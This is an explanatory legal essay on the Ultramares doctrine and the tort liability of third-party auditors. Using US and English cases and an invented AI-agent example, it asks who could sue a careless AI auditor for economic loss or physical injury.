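# The Ultramares doctrine and the liability of third-party AI auditors

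## The Ultramares decision and Cardozo's reasons

The Ultramares doctrine is a rule of American tort law that limits who can sue an auditor for carelessness. It applies when a company hires an outside auditor, the auditor does the work badly, and a stranger who trusted the result loses money. The company can sue the auditor under their contract. Whether the stranger can also sue is a harder question. In the best-known decision on it, *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court, held that accountants who had carelessly certified a false balance sheet were not liable in negligence to a lender they had never dealt with.

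The same question now arises for AI auditors, the outside people or bodies that check an AI developer's systems, practices or claims and report on them, including evaluators who test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard for audits of the most advanced developers, requiring the auditor to rigorously verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund most of today's assessments, almost always under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Most of the people who want to rely on the results, such as users, investors, insurers and policymakers, are not parties to those contracts. No court is known to have applied the Ultramares doctrine to an AI auditor, so its effect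 on one must be inferred from cases about accountants and other certifiers.

The law of negligence compensates people for harm caused by someone else's carelessness only if the careless person owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward them. A contract is one source of such a duty, and lawyers call the relationship between its parties privity. An auditor is in privity with its client (the party that engages it, usually the company under audit) but not with the client's lenders.

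Courts are also much more reluctant to find a duty to prevent pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. A lender whose borrower goes bankrupt suffers pure economic loss, whereas a driver's hospital bills after a crash follow from an injury. As recently as 2026, in *1992 Third Realty LLC v Third Ave NY Realty LLC*, a New York appeals court refused to let a property developer recover purely economic damages in negligence from a neighboring owner. The exact limits on recovery vary by state, and Ward Farnsworth, in *The Economic Loss Rule*, calls their emergence both the most important and the most confusing development of the past generation in American tort law. A stranger misled by an audit report will usually have lost only money, and will usually sue for negligent misrepresentation, which is carelessly giving false information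 that causes loss to someone who relies on it.

### The audit of Fred Stern & Co.

In January 1924, Fred Stern & Co., which imported and sold rubber and borrowed heavily to finance its business, hired the public accountants Touche, Niven & Co. as its auditors. The accountants had audited the company in each of the three previous years. They knew that it would show the certified balance sheet to banks, creditors, stockholders and trading partners as needed, and they supplied 32 serially numbered copies. Nobody told them who would receive the copies or how many transactions would depend on them.

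The balance sheet put the company's net worth at $1,070,715.26, but the company was insolvent. Its debts exceeded its assets by about $200,000, according to EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*. In a certificate attached to the balance sheet, the accountants stated as fact that it agreed with the company's accounts and with the explanations they had received. They also certified that, in their opinion, it presented "a true and correct view of the financial condition" of the company. The distinction between the statement of fact and the statement of opinion became important later.

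More than half of the accounts receivable, the money that customers supposedly owed, did not exist. On Sunday, February 3, 1924, a junior accountant named Siess finished posting the December entries from the company's journal to its ledger and got a total of $644,758.17. Romberg, the Stern employee in charge of the accounts, then added another $706,843.07 underneath. Siess saw the new figure and included it. He later said that he had put off checking it until the audit stage, and a jury could find that nobody ever checked it. The journal contained nothing to support the figure. The 17 invoices offered as support had no shipping numbers or customer order numbers, and Cardozo thought that a glance at them would have raised suspicion. The accountants had other warnings. They found and corrected errors of $303,863.20 in an inventory that the company had valued at $347,219.08. They also learned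 that the company had pledged the same accounts to as many as four banks at once, but they accepted Romberg's explanation.

Ultramares Corporation was a factor, a business that finances merchants by advancing money against their sales. When Stern asked for loans in March 1924, Ultramares insisted on a balance sheet certified by public accountants. It received one of the 32 copies and began to lend. It recovered some of the money. Its last three loans, in December, totaled $165,000, and by January 2, 1925, the Stern company was bankrupt. Ultramares sued the accountants for negligence in November 1926 and added a claim of fraud at the trial. The accountants' national institute filed a brief as a friend of the court, and Time reported that the whole profession had been watching the case as a likely precedent.

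| Court | Negligence claim | Fraud claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court | Jury awarded $187,576.32; judge then dismissed the claim | Judge dismissed it without asking the jury |
| Appellate Division (1930) | Reinstated the jury's award | Upheld the dismissal |
| Court of Appeals (1931) | Dismissed the claim | Ordered a new trial |

The intermediate appellate court split three to two in a decision that Saul Levy reprints in *Accountants' Legal Responsibility* (1954). Justice McAvoy wrote for the majority that accountants advertise independent audits as a safeguard for lenders and so take on a matching obligation. He reasoned that they can qualify a certificate if they do not want lenders to rely on it. Justice Finch dissented, writing that a professional certifies "for his client and not for all the world", and he contrasted the small fee with the enormous liability. He added that if Ultramares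 had asked the accountants whether it could rely on the certificate, they could have decided how thoroughly to check before accepting the risk.

### Why the lender could not sue for negligence

Cardozo, writing for a unanimous court, began by accepting that the evidence supported a finding that the audit was negligent. If the accountants owed Ultramares, the lender, the same duty of care that they owed Stern, the verdict was sound. The negligence claim therefore depended only on whether they owed that duty.

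Cardozo's most famous reason was that, if negligence were enough, a single undetected forgery could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants did not know how much anyone would lend in reliance on the certificate, how long Stern would keep showing it, or to whom. Cardozo inferred that the law probably does not impose a duty that makes a business so hazardous.

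H. Robert Shampaine disagreed in a student note written soon afterward, *Liability of Accountants to Third Parties for Negligence and Deceit*. He argued that a large class of likely victims is a reason to recognize a duty, because the danger is more widespread. This is a fair reply if the only problem is the size of the losses, but it addresses the uncertainty less well. An auditor who knows that one bank will lend a stated sum can check more carefully or charge more, which is much harder to judge when 32 copies are in unknown hands.

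Cardozo also asked whom the service was for. Here he had to address his own opinion in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), which Ultramares relied on. In that case, the seller of 905 bags of beans hired public weighers, told them who the buyers were and asked them to send the buyers a copy of the weight certificate. The buyers paid based on the certificate, then found when they tried to resell the beans that the shipment was 11,854 pounds short. They had no contract with the weighers, but the court let them recover the $1,261.26 they had overpaid. The weighers knew that the buyers' use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction".

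In 1931 Cardozo left Glanzer v. Shepard in place but read it narrowly. The weighers in that case had worked primarily to inform the buyers, even though the seller placed the order. Touche, Niven had worked primarily to give Stern a useful document, and only incidentally for whomever Stern chose to show it to. This distinction is real but one of degree, since Stern needed the certificate largely because lenders demanded it, and the Appellate Division majority had treated loans as the very purpose of the job. The cases differ more in what the certifier knew. The weighers had the buyers' name and the details of a single sale, so they could see roughly how much a mistake might cost.

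*A Reexamination of Glanzer v. Shepard* interprets the bean case even more narrowly, as part of a default rule for a three-way commercial arrangement among seller, buyer and weigher. On this view, it is a bit misleading to treat the ruling as a matter of tort at all. If that is right, the case does little to help a lender who appears only after the audit is over.

In *Glanzer*, Cardozo had described the weighers' fault as a carelessly performed service, not merely careless words. By 1931 he could no longer distinguish *Ultramares* on that ground, because his court had since held a railroad liable for words alone. The railroad had told an importer the wrong location for goods it was to store, so the importer's insurance did not cover them. But the railroad was answering a direct question from its own customer. Cardozo thought the relationship between speaker and listener was what mattered,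 and he found no comparable relationship between the accountants and Ultramares.

Cardozo's landmark opinion in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) seemed to point toward a wider duty. He held that a car manufacturer could be liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. A wheel made of defective wood had crumbled, and the car had collapsed and thrown the driver out. Whatever the contracts provide, a manufacturer must make a product carefully if it is reasonably certain to put "life and limb in peril" when negligently made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests.

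The class of people who might ride in a Buick is indeterminate too, so an indeterminate class cannot by itself rule out a duty. Cardozo replied that a manufacturer sets a physical force in motion, while Ultramares wanted the same liability for "the circulation of a thought". He said little about why this difference should be decisive. The most plausible explanation is that physical harm has natural limits. A bad wheel can hurt the people in or near one car, but any number of lenders can rely on copies of one certificate to lend any amount. This explanation is weaker when someone who relies on a careless certificate is physically injured, and courts treat such cases under separate rules.

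Cardozo's remaining arguments are about the effect on the rest of the law. New York courts had long held that carelessness alone is not deceit. Cardozo wrote that if nearly everyone who could sue over a fraudulent statement could also sue over a careless one, plaintiffs who had failed to prove fraud could have won on the same facts by suing for negligence instead. He thought so large a change should be left to the legislature. Shampaine answered that the two claims can remain distinct even if both apply to accountants. This seems logically correct, but the claims would still overlap in practice.

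Cardozo also warned that the duty would extend to other professions. Lawyers who certify that a city's bonds are valid would be liable to the investors who buy them. Title insurers would be liable to buyers at a land auction who had never paid a premium. The standard of care would change too, since an auditor with a duty to investors might have to be more suspicious of its client than the client's contract required. These examples show that the court was not giving special protection to accountants, though they will not persuade someone who thinks that bond lawyers should be liable to investors.

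### Why the fraud claim went back for trial

The court ruled for the accountants on negligence and against them on fraud. Cardozo held that they had a duty to be honest with the creditors and investors who would foreseeably see the certificate, and he defined fraud broadly enough to include "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none".

The first statement in the certificate, that the balance sheet agreed with the accounts, fell within this definition. A person who vouches for a fact from their own knowledge is liable if it is false, even if they believed it. A jury could find the statement false because the $706,843.07 appeared in the ledger but not in the journal behind it. The accountants said they could not recall whether they had looked at the 17 invoices. They admitted that if they had looked, they would have found enough irregularities to call for further investigation.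 Cardozo thought a jury might reasonably conclude that they had not looked.

The auditors' defense was that they had examined a sample of about 200 invoices and treated it as a fair indication of the rest, but they did not claim that it included any of the 17. Cardozo accepted that sampling was very likely enough for accounts that the company had entered in its books in the ordinary way. It was not enough for an item without such entries, where the auditor had to find out whether any accounts existed.

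The second statement was an opinion, and an honest mistake of opinion is not fraud. An opinion can still be fraudulent if its grounds are so flimsy that the speaker cannot have believed it. Gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, is not itself fraud, but a jury may treat it as evidence that the auditor did not really believe what it certified. The lower courts had never let a jury consider that inference, so the Court of Appeals ordered a new trial.

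Shampaine found it inconsistent that Ultramares was too remote from the accountants to sue them for negligence but close enough to sue them for fraud. A reasonable answer, which Cardozo did not spell out, is that an auditor can avoid fraud by not claiming to know or believe more than it does, but even a conscientious firm will sometimes be careless. Liability to the same long list of possible claimants is therefore a much heavier burden in negligence.

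After *Ultramares*, outsiders could still sue auditors for fraud, and a reader in the position of the bean buyers could still sue for negligence. Short accounts of the case can obscure this, and they often omit the new trial. The reference entry *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (Flesher, 2022) states that the court found for the accounting firm because there was no privity. It mentions that gross negligence could have produced liability, but a reader could easily conclude that the accountants had simply won, or that auditors were now immune to claims from outsiders. Flesher reports that auditors regarded the remarks on gross negligence as damaging because they doubted that juries could tell it from ordinary negligence. Green, a law professor quoted by Shampaine, even said that the decision gave accountants more responsibility, because anyone who certifies facts without qualification has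 to be correct, and diligence is no excuse.

Outsiders also continue to collect from auditors. Bloomberg Law's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026) describes a $34 million settlement between Deloitte and Scana shareholders, and an arbitration award of about $9 million to hedge fund investors who had sued the accounting firm BDO. The BDO award was still under appeal in April 2026. Neither followed a court finding that the auditor owed outsiders a duty of care.

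If courts apply this reasoning to AI auditors, the wording of a report will matter a great deal. An AI auditor might certify as fact, without running the tests, that a developer's safeguards block a certain kind of request. That statement would resemble the first half of the Touche certificate, and an investor who relied on it might have a fraud claim in New York even without a contract with the auditor. An auditor that ran the tests, made an honest mistake in them and reported its conclusion as an opinion would face much less legal risk. The investor would have to sue that auditor for negligence, and later courts have disagreed about how far to follow Cardozo on such claims.

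## Which readers of an audit report can sue for financial loss

American courts have three main rules for deciding which outsiders can sue a careless auditor over pure economic loss. New York's near-privity rule covers readers the auditor knew about and dealt with. Most states follow the intended-user rule, which covers a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on the report. Under the foreseeability rule, which few courts have adopted, an auditor owes a duty of care to every reader it should reasonably have expected.

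An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. A developer pays an AI auditor $500,000 to test an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The auditor carelessly misses a flaw, and the agent later destroys the customer records of businesses that use it. Three sets of users had relied on the audit:

- A bank loses $20 million. The developer had told the auditor that this bank would rely on the report, and the auditor had briefed the bank on its findings.
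- A hospital group loses $5 million. The auditor knew that the hospital group and a few other buyers would get the report, but never dealt with them.
- Some 50,000 small firms lose $2,000 each, or $100 million in total. They had read a public summary on the developer's website.

The example assumes that courts would treat these losses as purely economic. A claimant might instead argue that destroyed records are damaged property, which is subject to different rules.

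### The near-privity rule

New York's highest court set out the modern version of its rule in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen* (1985). An outsider who sues an auditor for negligence must show three things:

1. The auditor knew that the client would use the report for a particular purpose.
2. The auditor knew of a particular party that was supposed to rely on the report for that purpose.
3. The auditor did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party's reliance.

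The court decided two cases together. In one, the lender had received the audited statements from the borrower and never dealt with the auditor, and its claim failed. In the other, the auditor had been in direct and frequent contact with the lender, and the claim could proceed.

Later decisions made the third element hard to satisfy. According to the casebook chapter *Economic Harm*, the court held in 1988 that mailing a creditor one copy of the statements was not enough. In 1992 it held that a single unsolicited phone call from a lender was not enough either, reasoning that otherwise every lender would make such a call and get cheap insurance against bad loans. Feinman (2003), in *Liability of Accountants for Negligent Auditing*, adds that the audit partner had confirmed on that call that the figures would not change and that the opinion would be unqualified.

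The bank in the example can probably sue under this rule, so the auditor's exposure is about $20 million, or 40 times its fee. If the briefing was one short call that the bank requested after testing ended, the auditor could dispute the bank's right to sue by comparing the call to the 1992 case. Regular meetings, planned from the start as part of the audit, would make the bank's claim much stronger.

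The hospital group probably cannot sue under the New York rule, because the auditor had no dealings with it. The California Supreme Court criticized the requirement of such dealings in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). It said that an auditor that knows who will rely on its report, and for what transaction, already has notice of the risk, and that the New York court never explained why the auditor must do anything more. The hospital group could also cite an older New York case, *White v. Guarente* (1977), which allowed one of 40 limited partners to sue the partnership's auditor. The partners were a known group with a fixed membership, and their partnership agreement required the audit.

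### The intended-user rule

The intended-user rule comes from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes the Restatements to summarize the law, and courts can choose to adopt them. Feinman divides the section into seven elements:

1. The defendant supplied information in the course of its business, profession or employment, or in another transaction in which it had a financial interest.
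2. The information was false.
3. The defendant did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it.
4. The claimant justifiably relied on it, and this caused the harm.
5. The claimant is the person, or one of the limited group, whom the defendant intended to inform or knew that the recipient intended to inform.
6. The claimant relied on the information in a transaction that the defendant intended to influence, or knew that the recipient intended to influence, or in a substantially similar one.
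7. The claimant lost money.

The third subsection makes an exception to the fifth and sixth elements. Someone with a public duty to give the information is liable to everyone in the class the duty was created to benefit, in any transaction in which it is meant to protect them. The Institute's newer Restatement (Third) of Torts, on liability for economic harm, keeps essentially the same limits and exception in section 5.

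An auditor can owe a duty to a claimant whose name it does not know. If a client says it will use an audit to get a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. But if the auditor agreed to do the work on the understanding that only one named bank would see the report, it owes no duty to other lenders. The size and kind of transaction also matter. An auditor that expected a supplier to sell goods to the client on credit is not liable if the supplier buys a controlling stake in the client instead. An auditor that does a routine annual audit for no particular purpose generally owes outsiders no duty, even though it knows that lenders and investors often read such reports.

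Under this rule the bank and the hospital group can probably both sue, which raises the auditor's exposure to about $25 million. The hospital group would have to show that the auditor knew what the report was for. If the auditor thought the hospitals wanted the agent for a small trial on dummy data, but they gave the agent access to every patient's account, the transaction might be too different from the one the auditor expected.

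The closest technical precedent is *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (2010), in which the US District Court for the District of Arizona applied section 552 to a data-security auditor. CardSystems, a card payment processor, hired Savvis to certify that it complied with Visa's security rules. Savvis reported in June 2004 that CardSystems complied, and Merrick Bank then let CardSystems process payments for the bank's merchants. Hackers later broke into CardSystems and may have compromised as many as 40 million card accounts. A forensic report indicated that CardSystems had been storing unencrypted card data for more than five years. Merrick claimed $16 million in fraud losses, legal fees and penalties, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *liability for data security auditors* (2009).

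Savvis argued that Merrick was one of many banks that might have worked with CardSystems. Merrick answered that it belonged to a group of seven and had refused to let CardSystems handle transactions without the certificate. The judge let the claim continue. She had to take Merrick's allegations as true at that stage, so the order does not establish that Savvis was careless or owed Merrick a duty. The same court had already dismissed negligence claims by Cumis, an insurer of credit unions, because Savvis had told Cumis and the credit unions nothing that set them apart from everyone else in the Visa and MasterCard systems.

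The hospital group resembles Merrick, and the 50,000 small firms resemble the credit unions. The small firms' best argument is that the auditor knew the developer published the summary to persuade businesses like them to buy the agent. How strong this argument is depends on the state, because courts disagree about what an auditor must know. The California court requires the auditor to know "with substantial certainty" that a particular class of readers will rely on the report in a specific type of transaction. Massachusetts requires actual knowledge at the time of publication, though an auditor cannot avoid liability by deliberately ignoring what it would otherwise have learned. A Texas appeals court asked in 1986 what the auditor knew or should have known, which Feinman considers close to a foreseeability test. Even in Texas, the small firms would have to persuade a court that 50,000 members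 of the public are a limited class.

### The foreseeability rule

New Jersey's highest court extended auditors' liability furthest in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). The Rosenblums had sold their businesses to Giant Stores in exchange for Giant's shares. Giant had manipulated its books, and the shares became worthless. The court held that Giant's auditor, Touche Ross, owed a duty to everyone it should reasonably foresee receiving Giant's audited statements from the company for proper business purposes, provided they relied on the statements for those purposes. The auditor did not need to know about the particular deal.

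All the users in the example could qualify, so the auditor's exposure is up to $125 million, or 250 times its fee.

| Reader | Loss | Near-privity | Intended-user | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $20 million | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Hospital group | $5 million | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| 50,000 small firms | $100 million | No | Probably not | Probably, if they got the summary from the developer |
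| Likely exposure | | $20 million | $25 million | Up to $125 million |

The actual total could be far lower. *Rosenblum* covers only people who receive the report from the company, so a firm that read about the audit in a newspaper could not sue. The California court called this restriction unprincipled, since such readers are just as foreseeable. Each firm would also have to prove that it relied on the summary, and many would not sue over $2,000 except as a group.

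Few other states have adopted the foreseeability rule. Wisconsin adopted a version that lets courts limit liability for reasons of public policy. Mississippi's highest court endorsed foreseeability in a case it decided for the auditor on other grounds. In the mid-1990s New Jersey's legislature replaced *Rosenblum* with a near-privity test for accountants. Several other states, including Illinois, have passed laws that protect accountants from suits by most outsiders. These laws may not protect an AI auditor that is not an accounting firm. In New Jersey, a claimant could argue that *Rosenblum* still applies to such an auditor, though no court is known to have considered the point.

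### Why California refused a general duty

*Bily* gives the fullest judicial argument against the foreseeability rule. Arthur Young audited Osborne Computer's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983, and investors sued Arthur Young. Their expert put the true 1982 result at a loss of more than $3 million and found over 40 deficiencies in the audit. A jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The California Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for professional negligence, while intended users can sue for negligent misrepresentation under section 552.

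The court's first reason was that liability would be out of proportion to fault. The client writes the accounts, controls the information the auditor sees and decides who gets the report. When the client goes bankrupt, the auditor is often the only party left with money and may face claims for everything that anyone lent or invested. The investors' losses may also have had other causes. Osborne's backers wanted a quick profit in a booming market, and the court doubted that a better audit report would have stopped them.

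Shore (2000) replies in *Watching the Watchdog* that the number of claimants is limited, since they must have invested in the audited company, and that financial statements are out of date within a year. He would also make the auditor pay only for the part of the loss that its report caused. If a jury attributed a quarter of the bank's $20 million loss to the audit, the auditor would owe $5 million. Feinman, who presents both sides without choosing between them, mentions a further limit: a company can take on only so much debt or investment, and its auditor knows roughly how much.

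This last reply is much weaker for AI audits. The developer's size limits how much people can lend to or invest in it, but not how much its customers can lose by using its product. A small developer could sell an agent to thousands of much larger businesses. Shore's point about stale reports applies better to AI audits, because developers update their systems often and a reader who relies on an audit of an old version has a poor claim. His proposal for proportionate damages would also help, although auditors still could not predict how many claims they would face.

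The court's second reason was that lenders and investors can protect themselves by investigating the company, hiring their own auditor, demanding better terms or asking the existing auditor to work for them too. Shore objects that investors may be able to judge whether a business is risky, but they cannot check for themselves whether its accounts are accurate. Feinman describes an argument for wider liability that goes further, which is that the court's reasoning is backwards because a reader with enough bargaining power to get a special report needs the law's protection least.

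Here the example supports the critics, at least for the small firms. The bank could have commissioned its own tests, but a firm with $2,000 at stake will not spend $500,000 on an audit, and it has no leverage over the developer. Even so, the auditor may not be able to bear the small firms' losses. An auditor facing $125 million in claims on a $500,000 job might refuse the work or insist that the developer publish nothing.

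The court's third reason was that wider liability might not improve audits. If auditors expect to be sued whenever a client fails, however careful they were, they have less reason to take extra care. They may also raise their prices or avoid young industries where many companies fail. The court noted that nobody had shown it data showing that wider liability would improve audits.

Shore answers with a formula that auditors use to plan their work:

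Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves materially false accounts. It is the product of three other risks: inherent risk is the chance that an error would arise if the company had no internal checks, control risk is the chance that those checks would miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 10% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If the client's controls are weak and control risk is 80%, detection risk can be at most 12.5%, which requires a lot of testing. If the client improves its controls until control risk is 20%, the auditor can accept a detection risk of 50% and charge less. Shore argues that liability for negligence puts pressure on both auditor and client, because an auditor who is liable will refuse to cut its fee until the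 client makes such improvements.

The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on being able to estimate the risks. Accountants have detailed standards for doing this. AI auditors have no comprehensive framework of that kind, as the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explains, and they often must negotiate the criteria with the client. Feinman cites research suggesting that accountants respond to riskier clients by assigning more staff and time, and that their higher fees ordinarily cover the cost of litigation. But he finds the research as a whole inconclusive and thinks the choice of rule depends mainly on values.

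### Disclaimers, free evaluations and free speech

An auditor may be able to reduce its exposure under all three rules by stating who may use its report. Even *Rosenblum* applied only to opinions that placed no limit on who could receive them. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Defending third-party audit claims* (2013), the defense lawyer Henry Kinser recommends engagement letters that restrict a report to specified users and require the auditor's consent before anyone else gets it. He also advises auditors to limit their contact with third parties, especially in states where avoiding contact gives them legal protection. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but limiting contact is unfortunate in AI audits because a conversation with the auditor may be a buyer's best chance to find out what the tests did not cover.

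A restriction is less likely to work if the auditor knows the client will ignore it. Savvis had stamped every page of its report "CONFIDENTIAL" and "Not for redistribution", but the Arizona court still let Merrick's claim continue, partly because evidence of normal industry practice might show who would really use the report. Feinman also cites cases in which courts gave little effect to vague qualifications, or to disclaimers that were inconsistent with the job the auditor had agreed to do. The AI auditor in the example therefore could not count on a "developer use only" stamp to defeat the hospital group's claim. A clear statement of what it had not tested would probably help more, since nobody can justifiably rely on an audit for something it expressly left out.

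Some AI evaluators publish their reports instead of selling them to clients. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that publishes reviews of developers' safety claims. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed what the AI developer Anthropic had written about the danger of its models acting against their developers' intentions. Could a reader who lost money sue over such a review if it was careless?

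The first element of section 552 is met if the defendant supplied the information in the course of its business, profession or employment, even without a fee. Evaluating AI systems is METR's regular work. According to the Restatement's commentary, giving information in the course of business normally indicates a financial interest even when the recipient pays nothing, though this is not conclusive. A court could therefore find that METR satisfies the first element, but METR could reply that a charity informing the public is not engaged in the kind of commercial activity the section covers.

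The other elements would be harder for the reader to prove. The review is public, so its readers are not a limited group, and it concerns catastrophic risks, not whether to buy a product or lend money. Jurkovic and colleagues also state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, that the review was "relatively lightweight" and that Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part. Anyone who treated it as a thorough inspection would struggle to show justifiable reliance. Investors would have a stronger claim if METR knew that a developer planned to raise money by giving a review to a few of them by name.

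Evaluators might also say that their conclusions are opinions, which the law of misrepresentation often treats differently from facts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models it considered were low, but judged it "plausible" that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, the California court said in *Bily* that a professional opinion can count as a statement of fact if the speaker claims special expertise and the listener may reasonably rely on it. Arthur Young did not dispute that its audit opinions met this test, and an AI auditor that sells its expertise would also have trouble disputing it.

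Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have argued more broadly that their ratings are opinions on matters of public concern, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the agencies as it protects newspapers. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal court in New York rejected this defense for ratings provided to a select group of investors rather than to the public. If courts applied the same distinction to AI auditors, the defense would be strongest against the 50,000 small firms, which can rarely sue anyway, and weakest against the bank and the hospital group.

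## When a faulty certification leads to physical injury

Suppose the hospital group in the example also lets the AI agent update prescriptions. Because of a flaw that the auditor carelessly missed, the agent changes a patient's daily dose of a blood thinner from 5 milligrams to 50. She has a brain hemorrhage that leaves her with permanent injuries, which a court values at $3 million. She has never heard of the auditor. If she had lost only money, she would have almost no chance of winning a suit against it. Her claim for bodily injury is much stronger, because courts limit such claims in other ways.

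One reason is that physical harm usually has natural limits, as with the car wheel in *MacPherson*. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court quoted its own earlier remark that foreseeability may set "tolerable limits for most types of physical harm" but virtually no limit on other kinds. This argument is weaker for software, because thousands of hospitals can run copies of the same agent and one missed flaw could injure many people in the same week. But a defective drug can also injure many people, and courts still hold that drug manufacturers owe patients a duty of care.

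Another reason is that patients cannot protect themselves the way investors can. The California court contrasted investors with the "presumptively powerless consumer" of defective-product cases. A hospital patient may not know that software is setting the dose.

### The rules for physical harm

Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who negligently gives someone false information is liable for physical harm that results when the recipient reasonably relies on it. The victim can be the recipient or a third person whom the speaker should have expected the recipient's action to endanger. The speaker may have been careless in checking the information or in communicating it. Unlike section 552, which covers financial loss, section 311 does not require the speaker to have had a limited group of people or a particular transaction in mind.

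Section 324A deals with negligent undertaking, which is carelessly performing a service for one party that is needed to protect others from physical harm. It applies whether or not anyone paid for the service. The person who performed it is liable to an injured third person if at least one of these conditions is met:

- (a) The carelessness increased the risk of the harm.
- (b) The person had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the victim.
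- (c) The harm happened because the other party or the victim relied on the service.

| Rule | Whose reliance counts | What the patient would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 311 | The recipient of the information | The hospital group relied on the audit |
| Section 324A(a) | Nobody's | The careless audit increased the danger to her |
| Section 324A(b) | Nobody's | The auditor took over the developer's duty to protect patients |
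| Section 324A(c) | The client's or the victim's | The developer relied on the audit |

The hospital group's reliance clearly counts under section 311. It fits less easily under section 324A(c), because the hospital group is neither the auditor's client nor the victim. The patient's lawyer would therefore want to use both sections.

### Laboratories, seals and guidebooks

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware applied section 324A to a testing laboratory. Allen Hempstead, who worked for an apartment complex in Virginia, was helping to put out a fire in 1963 when a co-worker's extinguisher exploded and injured him. The manufacturer had hired Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit that tests products for fire and other hazards. The extinguisher's label included the laboratory's name and the words "Tested 500 pounds"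 and "Inspected".

The laboratory argued that it had no contract with Hempstead and had neither made nor sold the extinguisher. It also said that it only checked whether products met its standards before listing them, and did not approve designs. The judge called this distinction "straining at words", because a listing implied approval of the design. He found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability, so he had to predict what a Virginia court would do. He concluded that it would probably apply section 324A(a), and he sent the case to trial. For the ruling, he assumed that the laboratory had been careless, without deciding whether it had. The laboratory could still argue at trial that the manufacturer had joined the metal parts badly and that the design was sound.

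Hempstead did not have to show that he had read the label. The judge said that a careless approval had "obviously" increased the risk compared with a careful one. This reading favors claimants, because every careless inspection increases the risk by that measure, and conditions (b) and (c) would hardly ever matter. A stricter court could compare the careless approval with no approval. Hempstead might have won on that test too. The county required extinguishers in apartment houses, and its fire official could accept a model because a recognized laboratory had listed it. Without the listing, the official might have rejected this one. Similarly, the patient could argue that the hospital group would not have bought an unaudited agent.

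In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed a claim against the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* to proceed. A woman bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was severely injured. She said she had bought them because of their Good Housekeeping seal. Hearst told the magazine's readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". Her complaint alleged that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

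The court held that these allegations, if true, would amount to negligent misrepresentation, citing section 311. Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, and the seal implied that it had taken reasonable steps to examine them. Hearst could not escape liability by calling "good ones" an opinion, because it had presented itself as an independent expert. But the court refused to hold Hearst liable without fault. At most, Hearst had claimed to test samples, so it was not responsible for a manufacturing defect in a single pair.

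The court used the same policy factors that the California Supreme Court later used in *Bily*, including how foreseeable the harm was and how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it. It found a duty, whereas the court in *Bily* found no general duty. This suggests that the kind of harm and the victim's ability to avoid it matter more than the list of factors.

Courts have rejected claims when the defendant never vouched for the thing that caused the injury. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a claim against a magazine that had run an advertisement for a product without endorsing it. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), the family of a guest killed by an attacker at a motel listed in the club's guidebook argued that the club should have checked whether the area was safe. They lost because the guidebook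 contained no positive statement about security. An auditor that tested an AI agent only for racial bias could similarly argue that it never vouched for the agent's dosing if the agent later got a dose wrong.

The injury must also be physical. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms* (2021), a shopper complained that a certificate had misled her about how humanely a producer raised its chickens. She could not rely on *Hanberry* because the chicken had not injured her, as the law firm Severson explains.

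### A lost cargo and an injured passenger

English courts have also distinguished between damage to property and injury to people. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the loss of a cargo ship whose hull had cracked on a voyage from South America to Italy. The ship anchored off Puerto Rico in February 1986, and a surveyor for a classification society, a private body that certifies the condition of ships, recommended permanent repairs. The owners objected because this would have meant unloading the ship and putting it in dry dock. The surveyor then changed his mind and let the ship sail after temporary repairs. The welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank within a week.

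The cargo owner claimed $6 million, according to i-law. It settled with the shipowner for $500,000, the limit of the shipowner's liability, and sued the society for the remaining $5.5 million. The Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and should have foreseen the loss, but held by four to one that the society owed the cargo owner no duty of care. According to the CML CMI Database, shipping already had a system of contracts, international rules and insurance that divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and a new duty would have disturbed it. Lord Lloyd dissented. He did not see why the shipowner's contract with the cargo owner should protect a careless third party.

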